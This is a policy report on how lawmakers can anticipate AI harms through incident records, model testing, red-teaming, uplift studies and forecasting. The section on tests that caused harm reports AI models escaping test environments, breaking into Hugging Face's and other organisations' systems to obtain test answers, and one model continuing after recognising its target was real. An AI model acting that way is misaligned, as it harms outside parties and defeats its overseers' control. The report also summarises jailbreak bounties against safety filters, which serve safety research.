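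Sidhu and colleagues list predicting future harms from past incidents among the field's unsolved problems. Researchers already forecast incidents in epidemiology, aviation, cybersecurity and shipping, but work on AI incidents has mostly looked for patterns and causes in past cases. Sidhu and colleagues ask which of the other fields' methods would work for AI, and how a forecaster could recognise signs of a kind of failure that has not happened before. Fixed categories make such failures harder to recognise, because a scheme based on the technology of ten years ago would put most current incidents under "other". Editors could make some use of this by tracking whether that category grows.

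Before a product exists, developers can look for possible harms by using hypothetical cases instead of past ones. For *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) wrote short stories about biased AI in medical diagnosis and hiring, then asked people and a language model what harms might follow. But the answers show only which harms people find plausible, and the stories began with five well-known types of bias, so they were unlikely to reveal a harm with an unfamiliar cause.

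How much this limit matters depends on how often AI causes a new kind of harm. For nudification tools and companion chatbots, better records would have given lawmakers earlier estimates of scale, but the basic warnings already existed. Wrongful arrests from face recognition are a better example of what records miss, because no database built from news reports could have included Nijeer Parks's case when San Francisco voted on its ban.

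## What can testing a model reveal before the public is harmed?

A model has most of its abilities before any customer uses it, so testing can start earlier than incident records, which begin when somebody is hurt or nearly hurt. Testers use three main methods, and a lawmaker needs to know which one produced a result.

In an *ability test*, testers give a model a fixed set of tasks and count how many it completes. They often switch off its safeguards to learn the worst it could do. Red-teaming, in which people try to make a system produce harm, mostly shows how well its safeguards work. In an *uplift study*, researchers give some people a model and others only ordinary resources, such as the internet, then compare how well the groups do at a dangerous task or a harmless substitute for one.

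Enforcing a capability ban requires ability tests. Red-teaming is more useful for the EU's ban on sexual images, because an authority has to decide whether an image generator's safeguards are adequate. Uplift studies are the best guide to whether restricting a model would make anyone safer, since a model adds little danger if it provides only information that people could easily find elsewhere.

### An ability test of Kimi K3

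In 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They asked it to attack a simulated company network, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the 32-step task. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the US models with the strongest hacking skills reached step 28.5.

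The institutes also tested whether models could exploit software flaws. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, scored 24 percent, according to TechInformed. On 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

A lawmaker can learn from this roughly how far a model that anyone can download was behind the best restricted ones. The estimate for K3 is less certain than the others because the institutes could run only some of their tests on it. Low scores are also weaker evidence than high ones, since a model may score low only because the testers did not find the best way to use it.

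### Red-teaming Claude

In early 2025, Anthropic published the results of a red-teaming exercise. It had built filters to stop its model Claude from helping people make weapons of mass destruction, and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get past them. To win, a participant had to find one technique that made Claude answer all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded.

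Those filters also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version and opened it to the public for a week that February. Of the 339 people who took part, four got through all eight levels, one of them using a single technique for all of them. The two rounds show that a safeguard can survive a good deal of expert effort, and that a modest change to it or a new group of attackers can then produce a different result. The second round isn't evidence that the original filters were weak, because it tested different ones.

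Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to suspend both for reasons of national security, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). A technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the order. By 1 July the models were available again, with a new filter that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

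That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. In practice, a company may notice and block someone who keeps trying, so its response to the first few failed attempts matters more than the filter's success rate.

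The order came closer to banning a capability in advance than anything campaigners have won, but it applied to only two models from one company and lasted about three weeks.

### Measuring uplift

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran an uplift study, which it described in the model's safety report. Small groups had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another could also use Opus 4 without its usual safeguards. Outside graders scored the first group's plans at 25 percent on average and the second group's at 63 percent, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold improvement would add significantly to the risk.

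Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. If both were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). The study therefore did not show whether Opus 4 had passed the fivefold mark. Anthropic said it could not rule out the danger and released the model with stricter protections, which was sensible given the uncertainty.

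Someone with a good plan for a weapon is also still far from making one. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with help from AI models or with the internet alone. Only about four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6 percent). With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and the AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks.

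The Active Site results appeared in early 2026, when companies were already selling stronger models than the ones in the trial. Uplift studies come closest to measuring the danger itself, but they generally take so long that the results may describe models few people still use.

### How Anthropic and Moonshot changed their releases

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), people could use the model's hacking skills to cause serious damage without safeguards. Fable, the public version, therefore passed questions on some topics to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and some of the redirected questions were harmless. Mythos had fewer restrictions, and at first only a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure could use it.

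Anthropic kept this arrangement in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, while everyone else gets the same underlying model with strong safeguards in both fields. Anthropic thus restricts who can use the model's abilities in these fields without removing them from the model. It can tighten the filters or withdraw access at any time, as long as nobody steals the model.

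Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, because it planned to let anyone download the model and would not be able to recall copies. Instead, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

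| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81 percent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 percent |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that rise. One likely reason is that much of hacking is ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted its model to be good at.

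Anyone who wanted the missing ability could also use DeepSeek's model, which scored higher. One company's restraint therefore does little to limit what attackers can get, although it would matter more if every developer of open models did the same. Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing the score without the cuts, because otherwise nobody outside the company could have judged how much difference the cuts made.

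### What tests miss

Testers mostly find the harms they look for. A developer that tests for hacking and weapons could easily miss a chatbot's slow effect on a lonely teenager. Testers can simulate months of conversation, but someone has to think of the harm first. Red-teamers have more freedom than people running a fixed test, so they are more likely to find something unexpected.

Test results are also a poor guide to how many people will use an ability. GPT-2 could write credible fake news, but OpenAI found hardly any misuse. DeepNude, which made sexual images, was crude by today's standards, but the harm from such images grew because so many people wanted to make them. A lawmaker who ranked dangers by technical ability alone would probably have put DeepNude near the bottom.

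Companies usually choose which tests to run and which results to publish. They can also test a different version from the one they sell, or stop testing once they get a reassuring result. Governments can correct for some of this by running their own tests, as the British and American institutes did with K3. The European Commission says independent, qualified outside evaluators are critical to the credibility of testing under the AI Act, and its AI Office has been working with experts on what to require of them. The EU is also expanding its own testing capacity and aims to have it working by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

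### Could tests have prevented the sexual images?

Testing may tell lawmakers nothing useful about a harm that is already well known. Months before the Grok episode, journalists had reported that Grok would undress women in photographs on request. Anyone at xAI could have confirmed this within minutes, using a photograph of a consenting colleague. xAI lacked a strong enough reason to fix the problem, and more testing would not have given it one.

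Tests could still have helped if a law had required xAI to act on the results. Suppose an authority had sent the same 200 requests to five image generators, and four had refused at least 190 while Grok refused 20. Grok's safeguards would clearly have been inadequate under the state-of-the-art standard in the EU's new ban. Testing a website that exists to undress people in images is pointless, because its owners already know it can produce those images.

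Testing whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material can itself be a crime. British law forbids making or possessing an indecent image of a child, including a realistic one made with AI, and has no general exception for safety research. If a tester asks a model for such an image and the safeguards fail, the tester may have broken the law. Developers could check whether a model refused such requests in writing, but they could not safely find out what an image generator would produce.

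In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that lets ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test models under strict conditions. Authorised testers can also check for safeguards against extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse material online and has it removed, recorded 426 reports of AI-made abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024.

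The amendment removes a real obstacle by permitting testing, but it doesn't require it. The children's charity NSPCC wanted developers to be required to test, which would be more effective because the companies with the weakest safeguards are probably the least likely to volunteer. Authorised testing also does little about people who retrain freely available models themselves. In the EU, the new ban lets each country decide whether testers have a legal defence, so a company may be able to run a test in one member state that would be risky in another.

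### The tests that caused harm

In July 2026 two companies disclosed that their tests had harmed outsiders. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that several of its models had left a closed test environment while it was assessing their hacking skills. The models reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

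Anthropic then reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

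Anthropic blames its incidents mainly on a failure to set up and monitor the tests properly. The evidence supports much of this explanation, because Claude was doing the task it had been given and mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. But the explanation is also convenient for a company that sells the model, and it fits Claude Opus 4.7 less well. That model recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. The newest of the three models stopped once it realised that its target was real, though three incidents are too few to establish that newer models behave better.

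More cases emerged in August. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports a study by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent, compared with roughly one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. The rates probably depend heavily on how testers set up the task and what access they allow, so neither is a good estimate of how often an agent would do this in ordinary use.

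On 27 June, before the breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents moving through the company's network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. They may have had good reasons at the time, and the alert looks more ominous now that the outcome is known. Even so, the tool worked, and the failure was in how the company responded to the alert.

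### The EU's inquiries

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By 26 August the Commission had made its first regulatory move under the Act, asking more than 30 AI companies about their safety and security measures (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In its requests to developers of the most advanced models, the office asked, among other things, whether companies run the models in environments the models cannot break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal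 investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said it was still assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of the company's yearly sales.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these events. The Act requires developers to evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market, but it exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers internal testing. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during research.

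The escapes show that a model can now harm outsiders before its release, which weakens the case for exempting research. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. If the lawyers are right, a company could run such a model for years without the Act's duties applying.

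## Who makes forecasts about AI, and how accurate are they?

A test shows what a model can do today, but a ban drafted today may not apply for years. The European Union's first AI bans began to apply nearly four years after the Commission proposed them. Anyone who drafts a ban therefore relies on a forecast, even if nobody has put it into numbers. People who make numerical forecasts about AI mostly use one of four methods, and some of their forecasts are much easier to check than others.

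### Four methods

In *structured expert elicitation*, researchers ask specialists how likely a clearly defined event is by a certain date, such as an epidemic of a certain size in 2028. Each expert answers alone, so that a senior colleague cannot sway the others. Before taking the median, the researchers may show everyone the answers and reasons and let them revise. They can also ask conditional questions, such as how likely the epidemic would be if AI could do a certain thing. Elicitation works for events that have never happened, but the answers depend heavily on whom the researchers invite.

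In a *forecasting tournament*, organisers publish a long list of questions, participants give a probability for each, and the organisers score the forecasts once the answers are known. Luck matters less as the number of questions grows. People with outstanding records in these tournaments are called *superforecasters*. Tournaments suit questions that have an answer within months, because participants lose interest if they have to wait ten years for a score.

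*Trend extrapolation* starts from repeated measurements. The best-known example in AI comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests what models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It runs a model on each task six times. It then fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, which can be written as

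chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>).

Here *h* is the *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, and β describes how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 2 hours and β is 1, the model has a 25 percent chance of completing a 6-hour task and an 80 percent chance of completing a 30-minute one. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates, and forecasters extend the trend line.

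The fourth method is the *scenario*, a dated account of what could happen from a chosen starting point, including how companies and governments would respond at each step. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the most widely read one, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes companies that use AI to speed up their own research, and in one of its two endings humans lose control. A scenario can reveal consequences that a single probability doesn't show, but a long series of events is unlikely to happen in full even if each event is plausible. If each of ten steps has an 80 percent chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent.

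### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 40 percent | 0.36 | 0.16 |

A single outcome can mislead. If a harm occurs, the person who gave it a 40 percent chance looks more accurate than the person who said 10 percent, but events with a 10 percent chance do happen one time in ten. If both people give the same forecasts for ten similar harms and one occurs, the 10 percent forecaster is more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.09 compared with 0.18 for the 40 percent forecaster.

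Forecasts of rare harms take far longer to check. Suppose one person puts the yearly chance of a large man-made epidemic at 0.3 percent and another puts it at 1.5 percent, five times as high. After a year without an epidemic, their forecasts score 0.000009 and 0.000225, and both look almost perfect. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of fifty years without an epidemic would be 86 percent under the lower forecast and 47 percent under the higher one, so even that record would favour the lower forecast by less than two to one.

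### The tournament of 2022

Nobody can wait that long, so it would help if people who do well on questions that resolve soon were also more reliable on rare disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tested this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers.

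Participants badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what models went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
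| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and that one surprise affected all four questions, so the results are not four separate failures. But participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A lawmaker could not have corrected these forecasts simply by assuming faster progress in every field.

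Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual answers, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

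Many of the questions were easy for the rules because they concerned slow changes or unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no disaster scores very well until one happens, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to prevent one.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views about the risks from AI by 2100. The best short-term forecasters included both worried and unworried people, so governments cannot settle arguments about catastrophic AI by asking whoever has the best score so far. The answers to the next large group of questions will be known in 2030.

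### A forecast of harm

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI and biological weapons, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, summarises answers from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI abilities and safeguards would change that chance.

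| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 percent |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5 percent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 percent |
| The same, but with protected models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4 percent |

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. When the institute and the non-profit SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's model o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then put the risk at 1.5 percent rather than 0.3 percent. The experts might not have accepted that conclusion, because a model passing the test years early may show that the test was easier than they had thought. But a government that had read only the first line of the table would have been using an outdated estimate.

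Estimates of harm will be almost impossible to score, for the reasons the Brier example illustrates, but researchers can check forecasts of the steps that lead to harm. In a laboratory trial by Active Site, novices with AI help did no better overall than those with only the internet. Forecasters made predictions about the result before Active Site published it, and superforecasters came closer than biosecurity and virology experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of how likely an outbreak was in 2028.

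They also said that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the chance of an outbreak would about double. They expected harm to grow more slowly than ability, presumably because an attacker still needs materials, a motive and a way to avoid being caught. This is useful to lawmakers, who might otherwise assume that a fivefold jump on a test means a fivefold jump in danger.

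### How far does the trend go?

METR's trend is the most influential forecast of AI ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025.

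A forecaster who extends the trend doubles the current horizon once every doubling period. Starting from 27 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 270 hours a year later. The slower rate of 2019 to 2025, roughly one doubling every seven months, gives about 90 hours. The forecast is therefore three times as long under the recent trend as under the long one, and it is not possible to tell from the data which trend will hold.

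The growth rate of time horizons seems better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error is possible because timing people on long tasks is expensive. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, people had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 long tasks. The new mix of tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

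Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. The statistician Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extends the trend line assumes that later tenfold increases will resemble the recent ones.

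In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, used the trend to forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with lower and upper estimates of 15 and 40. The best measured model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

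METR's November figure was very close to the January forecast and far below the correction. The comparison is not quite fair, because METR had since moved to harder tasks, and Cotra had warned that the old ones could no longer measure the strongest models. It is still a good example of how a forecaster can move away from a sound estimate because of one striking result.

Performance at work may lag further behind. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI's work inside the companies. For 80 percent success, Naam put the extrapolated horizon in September at 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Naam somewhat overstates the gap, because the 26.7 hours were converted from a general index of AI ability. METR's own estimate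 of 27 hours is for 50 percent success, and horizons are much shorter at 80 percent. Naam's critics also objected that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. But even a gap a tenth as large would matter to anyone planning a law around what AI can do in an ordinary office.

Naam also thinks *AI 2027* greatly overestimated progress, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded the same month that events were several months ahead of the scenario. They were checking different parts of it. Naam looked at how long a task AI could finish reliably, while Mowshowitz relied on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI 2027* at least gave figures that others could test, which most scenario writers avoid.

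### Can AI do the forecasting?

AI systems have recently become about as good as professional forecasters on short questions. The forecasting site Metaculus ran a contest from January to April 2026 in which 173 AI systems, or bots, answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus compared the professionals' median with the median of the ten best bots. On the score it used, zero means equal accuracy and a negative number means the bots did worse.

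| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer. Combining more bots did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, probably because the weak bots lowered the median.

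AI systems have also risen in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In one round, people took the first two places and an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the next round, an AI system was leading on 20 August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), and the news agency AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second in September. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but the standings are public.

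The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July on a separate benchmark. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed in *Not So Fast*, arguing that AI systems rely on market prices and overreact to news that experienced people ignore. It also wrote that professionals had led on Metaculus "by a large margin", which matches the results for 2025 but not 2026. Its better point is that Metaculus asks about the near future, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2035 will be.

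Metaculus also runs its own bots and instructs them to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for most questions about elections and car sales, but the same habit could lead a forecaster to give AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a mathematics gold medal.

### Abilities and harms

A ban needs a forecast of harm, but most of the forecasts in this record are about abilities or everyday events. Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted test scores, and METR measures performance on tasks. The forecasts in the biological study were about deaths, but it may be decades before anyone can usefully judge their accuracy.

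An AI capability does harm only if people can access it, want to use it and succeed. Even with a perfect forecast of image quality in 2019, a legislator would not have known how many women people would target with nudification tools.

Most harms that lead to bans are common, and forecasts of common harms can be checked quickly. In January 2025, for example, forecasters could have given a range for how many reports of AI-made abuse material the Internet Watch Foundation would record by the end of October. The charity already counts these reports, and the figure came out that November, so forecasters could have compared it with their range and improved within a year. They would also have had to think about demand as well as technology. The best-known forecasting contests rarely include such questions, perhaps because funders and participants find catastrophes and new models more interesting.

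### Who has to listen?

People and organizations that warn about AI differ more in what happens after they report a harm than in how well they can foresee it.

| Who warns | Mandate | Access to information | Interests | Must anyone reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Advises the AI Office and can issue alerts about general-purpose models | Can ask the Commission to demand information from a company | Members must be independent of AI providers | The Commission may investigate, but the AI Act does not oblige it to |
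| UN scientific panel | Summarises evidence every year, outside military uses | What others publish or volunteer | Experts serve in a personal capacity, but governments approve them | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarises research on the risks of general-purpose AI | Mostly published research | Academics lead it; Britain's AI institute supports it | No |
| National AI institutes | Test models and advise governments | Often early access, by agreement with companies | Belong to departments that also promote industry | No general duty |
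| Company teams | Advise managers on tests and safeguards | The best of all | Their employer earns money from releases | Managers, under rules the company mostly writes itself |
| Campaign groups | Set by their members or funders | Public sources and leaks | Need support and donations | The Commission, after a successful citizens' initiative |
| People affected | None | Their own experience | Want the harm to stop | An authority must consider a complaint that the AI Act has been breached |

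The EU's panel comes closest to having a way to raise an alarm. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send a *qualified alert* before anyone has been harmed, if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The Commission can then demand documents or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to do either. An alert cannot change the list of banned practices in Article 5. And because alerts concern general-purpose models, the panel could not easily use one against a small website built only to undress people in images.

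The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The report and the UN panel both avoid telling governments what to do. This makes it easier for rival states to accept their findings, though the United States still voted against appointing the panel's 40 members. Both also address governments in general, so no particular minister has to explain a failure to act.

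National institutes often learn more, because companies let them test models before release. But institutes that depend on voluntary access have a reason not to embarrass those companies. Institutes can test open models such as Kimi K3 without permission, which may be why some of the frankest public results concern foreign models.

Company teams know the most and have the strongest reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when AI research makes its models improve at twice the fastest earlier rate. In its filing to go public, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it already has, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which outside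 evaluators had unusually deep access to the company.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to keep confidential information from other developers, which is plausible because a description of what speeds up research would help competitors speed up theirs. But lawmakers must then trust a conclusion they cannot check, about a threshold that Anthropic wrote and applies to itself. California's SB 53 goes a little further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, though the state does not have to respond.

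Campaign groups rarely have such evidence, but in the European Union they can require the Commission to respond formally within six months if they collect a million valid signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries. The Commission does not have to propose a law. It is also usually much easier to collect that many signatures after a scandal than before one.

People harmed by an AI use are often the first to know about it. Women whose photographs Grok users had altered in May 2025 could have described the problem more precisely than any panel. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority, but only about a breach of the Act, so it is of little use to people who find a harm the Act doesn't cover. Sexual deepfakes did not breach Article 5 until December 2026.

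Other laws oblige officials to answer warnings. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes in the United States, sends the Secretary of Transportation a safety recommendation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, stating whether the department will adopt it and, if not, why. A similar duty in Europe would have made the Commission explain in writing why labelling deepfakes was enough, though it would not have required a ban on nudification tools in 2019. Victims and members of the Parliament could have challenged that explanation years before the Grok episode.

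## When is it right to ban a use before the evidence is in?

If officials had to answer warnings in writing, they would often say that the evidence was too thin. That is sometimes a good reason to wait and sometimes an excuse. Since 2024, researchers have argued about how to tell which it is, mostly under the name "evidence-based AI policy".

### The case for waiting

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes and opposes a position from a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 others. Bommasani's group wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". That standard would apply to bans, because few policies commit a government more.

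There is a good case for requiring strong evidence before a ban. A ban stops useful applications along with harmful ones, and officials who act on a guess may forbid the wrong thing. Forecasters badly misjudged what AI could do by 2025, and they have even less of a track record on harms. Supporters of a high standard also want to know the *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools. Uplift studies try to measure this.

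These supporters want governments to encourage tests before release, make companies disclose more about safety, record harms after release, and protect outside researchers who probe models for flaws. Politicians have taken up the demand for evidence more readily than the proposals for collecting it. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

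### The case for acting sooner

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A tester can easily check whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group, but not whether it subtly associates the group with worse jobs.

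A clean record can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier to neglect safety warnings. But nine successes prove little, because a shuttle with a 10 percent chance of disaster on every launch would still have a 39 percent chance (0.9<sup>9</sup>) of surviving nine of them.

Industries facing regulation have often asked for more evidence to gain time. Casper and colleagues print three quotations and ask readers to guess their sources. One comes from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. These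 ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute its argument.

The tobacco example supports a narrower conclusion than Casper and colleagues draw from it. The US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, so by 1965 Congress had good evidence, though the industry was disputing it. Congress failed to act on a warning that would have met a high standard of evidence, honestly applied. They also chose their historical cases knowing that the dangers had turned out to be real.

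Their argument is stronger for disasters without precedent. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observes that the evidence of an AI catastrophe would be the catastrophe itself, so ideally nobody will ever have it. Most bans so far concern a different kind of harm. If a nudification tool has harmed a hundred people, that is ample evidence for a ban, and a legislature that acts on it can still protect most of the people the tool would otherwise harm.

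European law also lets governments restrict something before scientists have established that it is dangerous, under the *precautionary principle*. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites rulings that allow restrictions when studies are inconclusive but a real threat to public health remains possible, provided the restrictions are objective and do not discriminate. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice let Sweden keep a ban on industrial use of the solvent trichloroethylene, although researchers could not say what level of exposure was dangerous. These rulings concern health, so they may not apply to harms such as unfair scoring. But they suggest that the European Commission could have asked for less than "substantial evidence" when it reviewed Article 5.

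### Where the two sides agree

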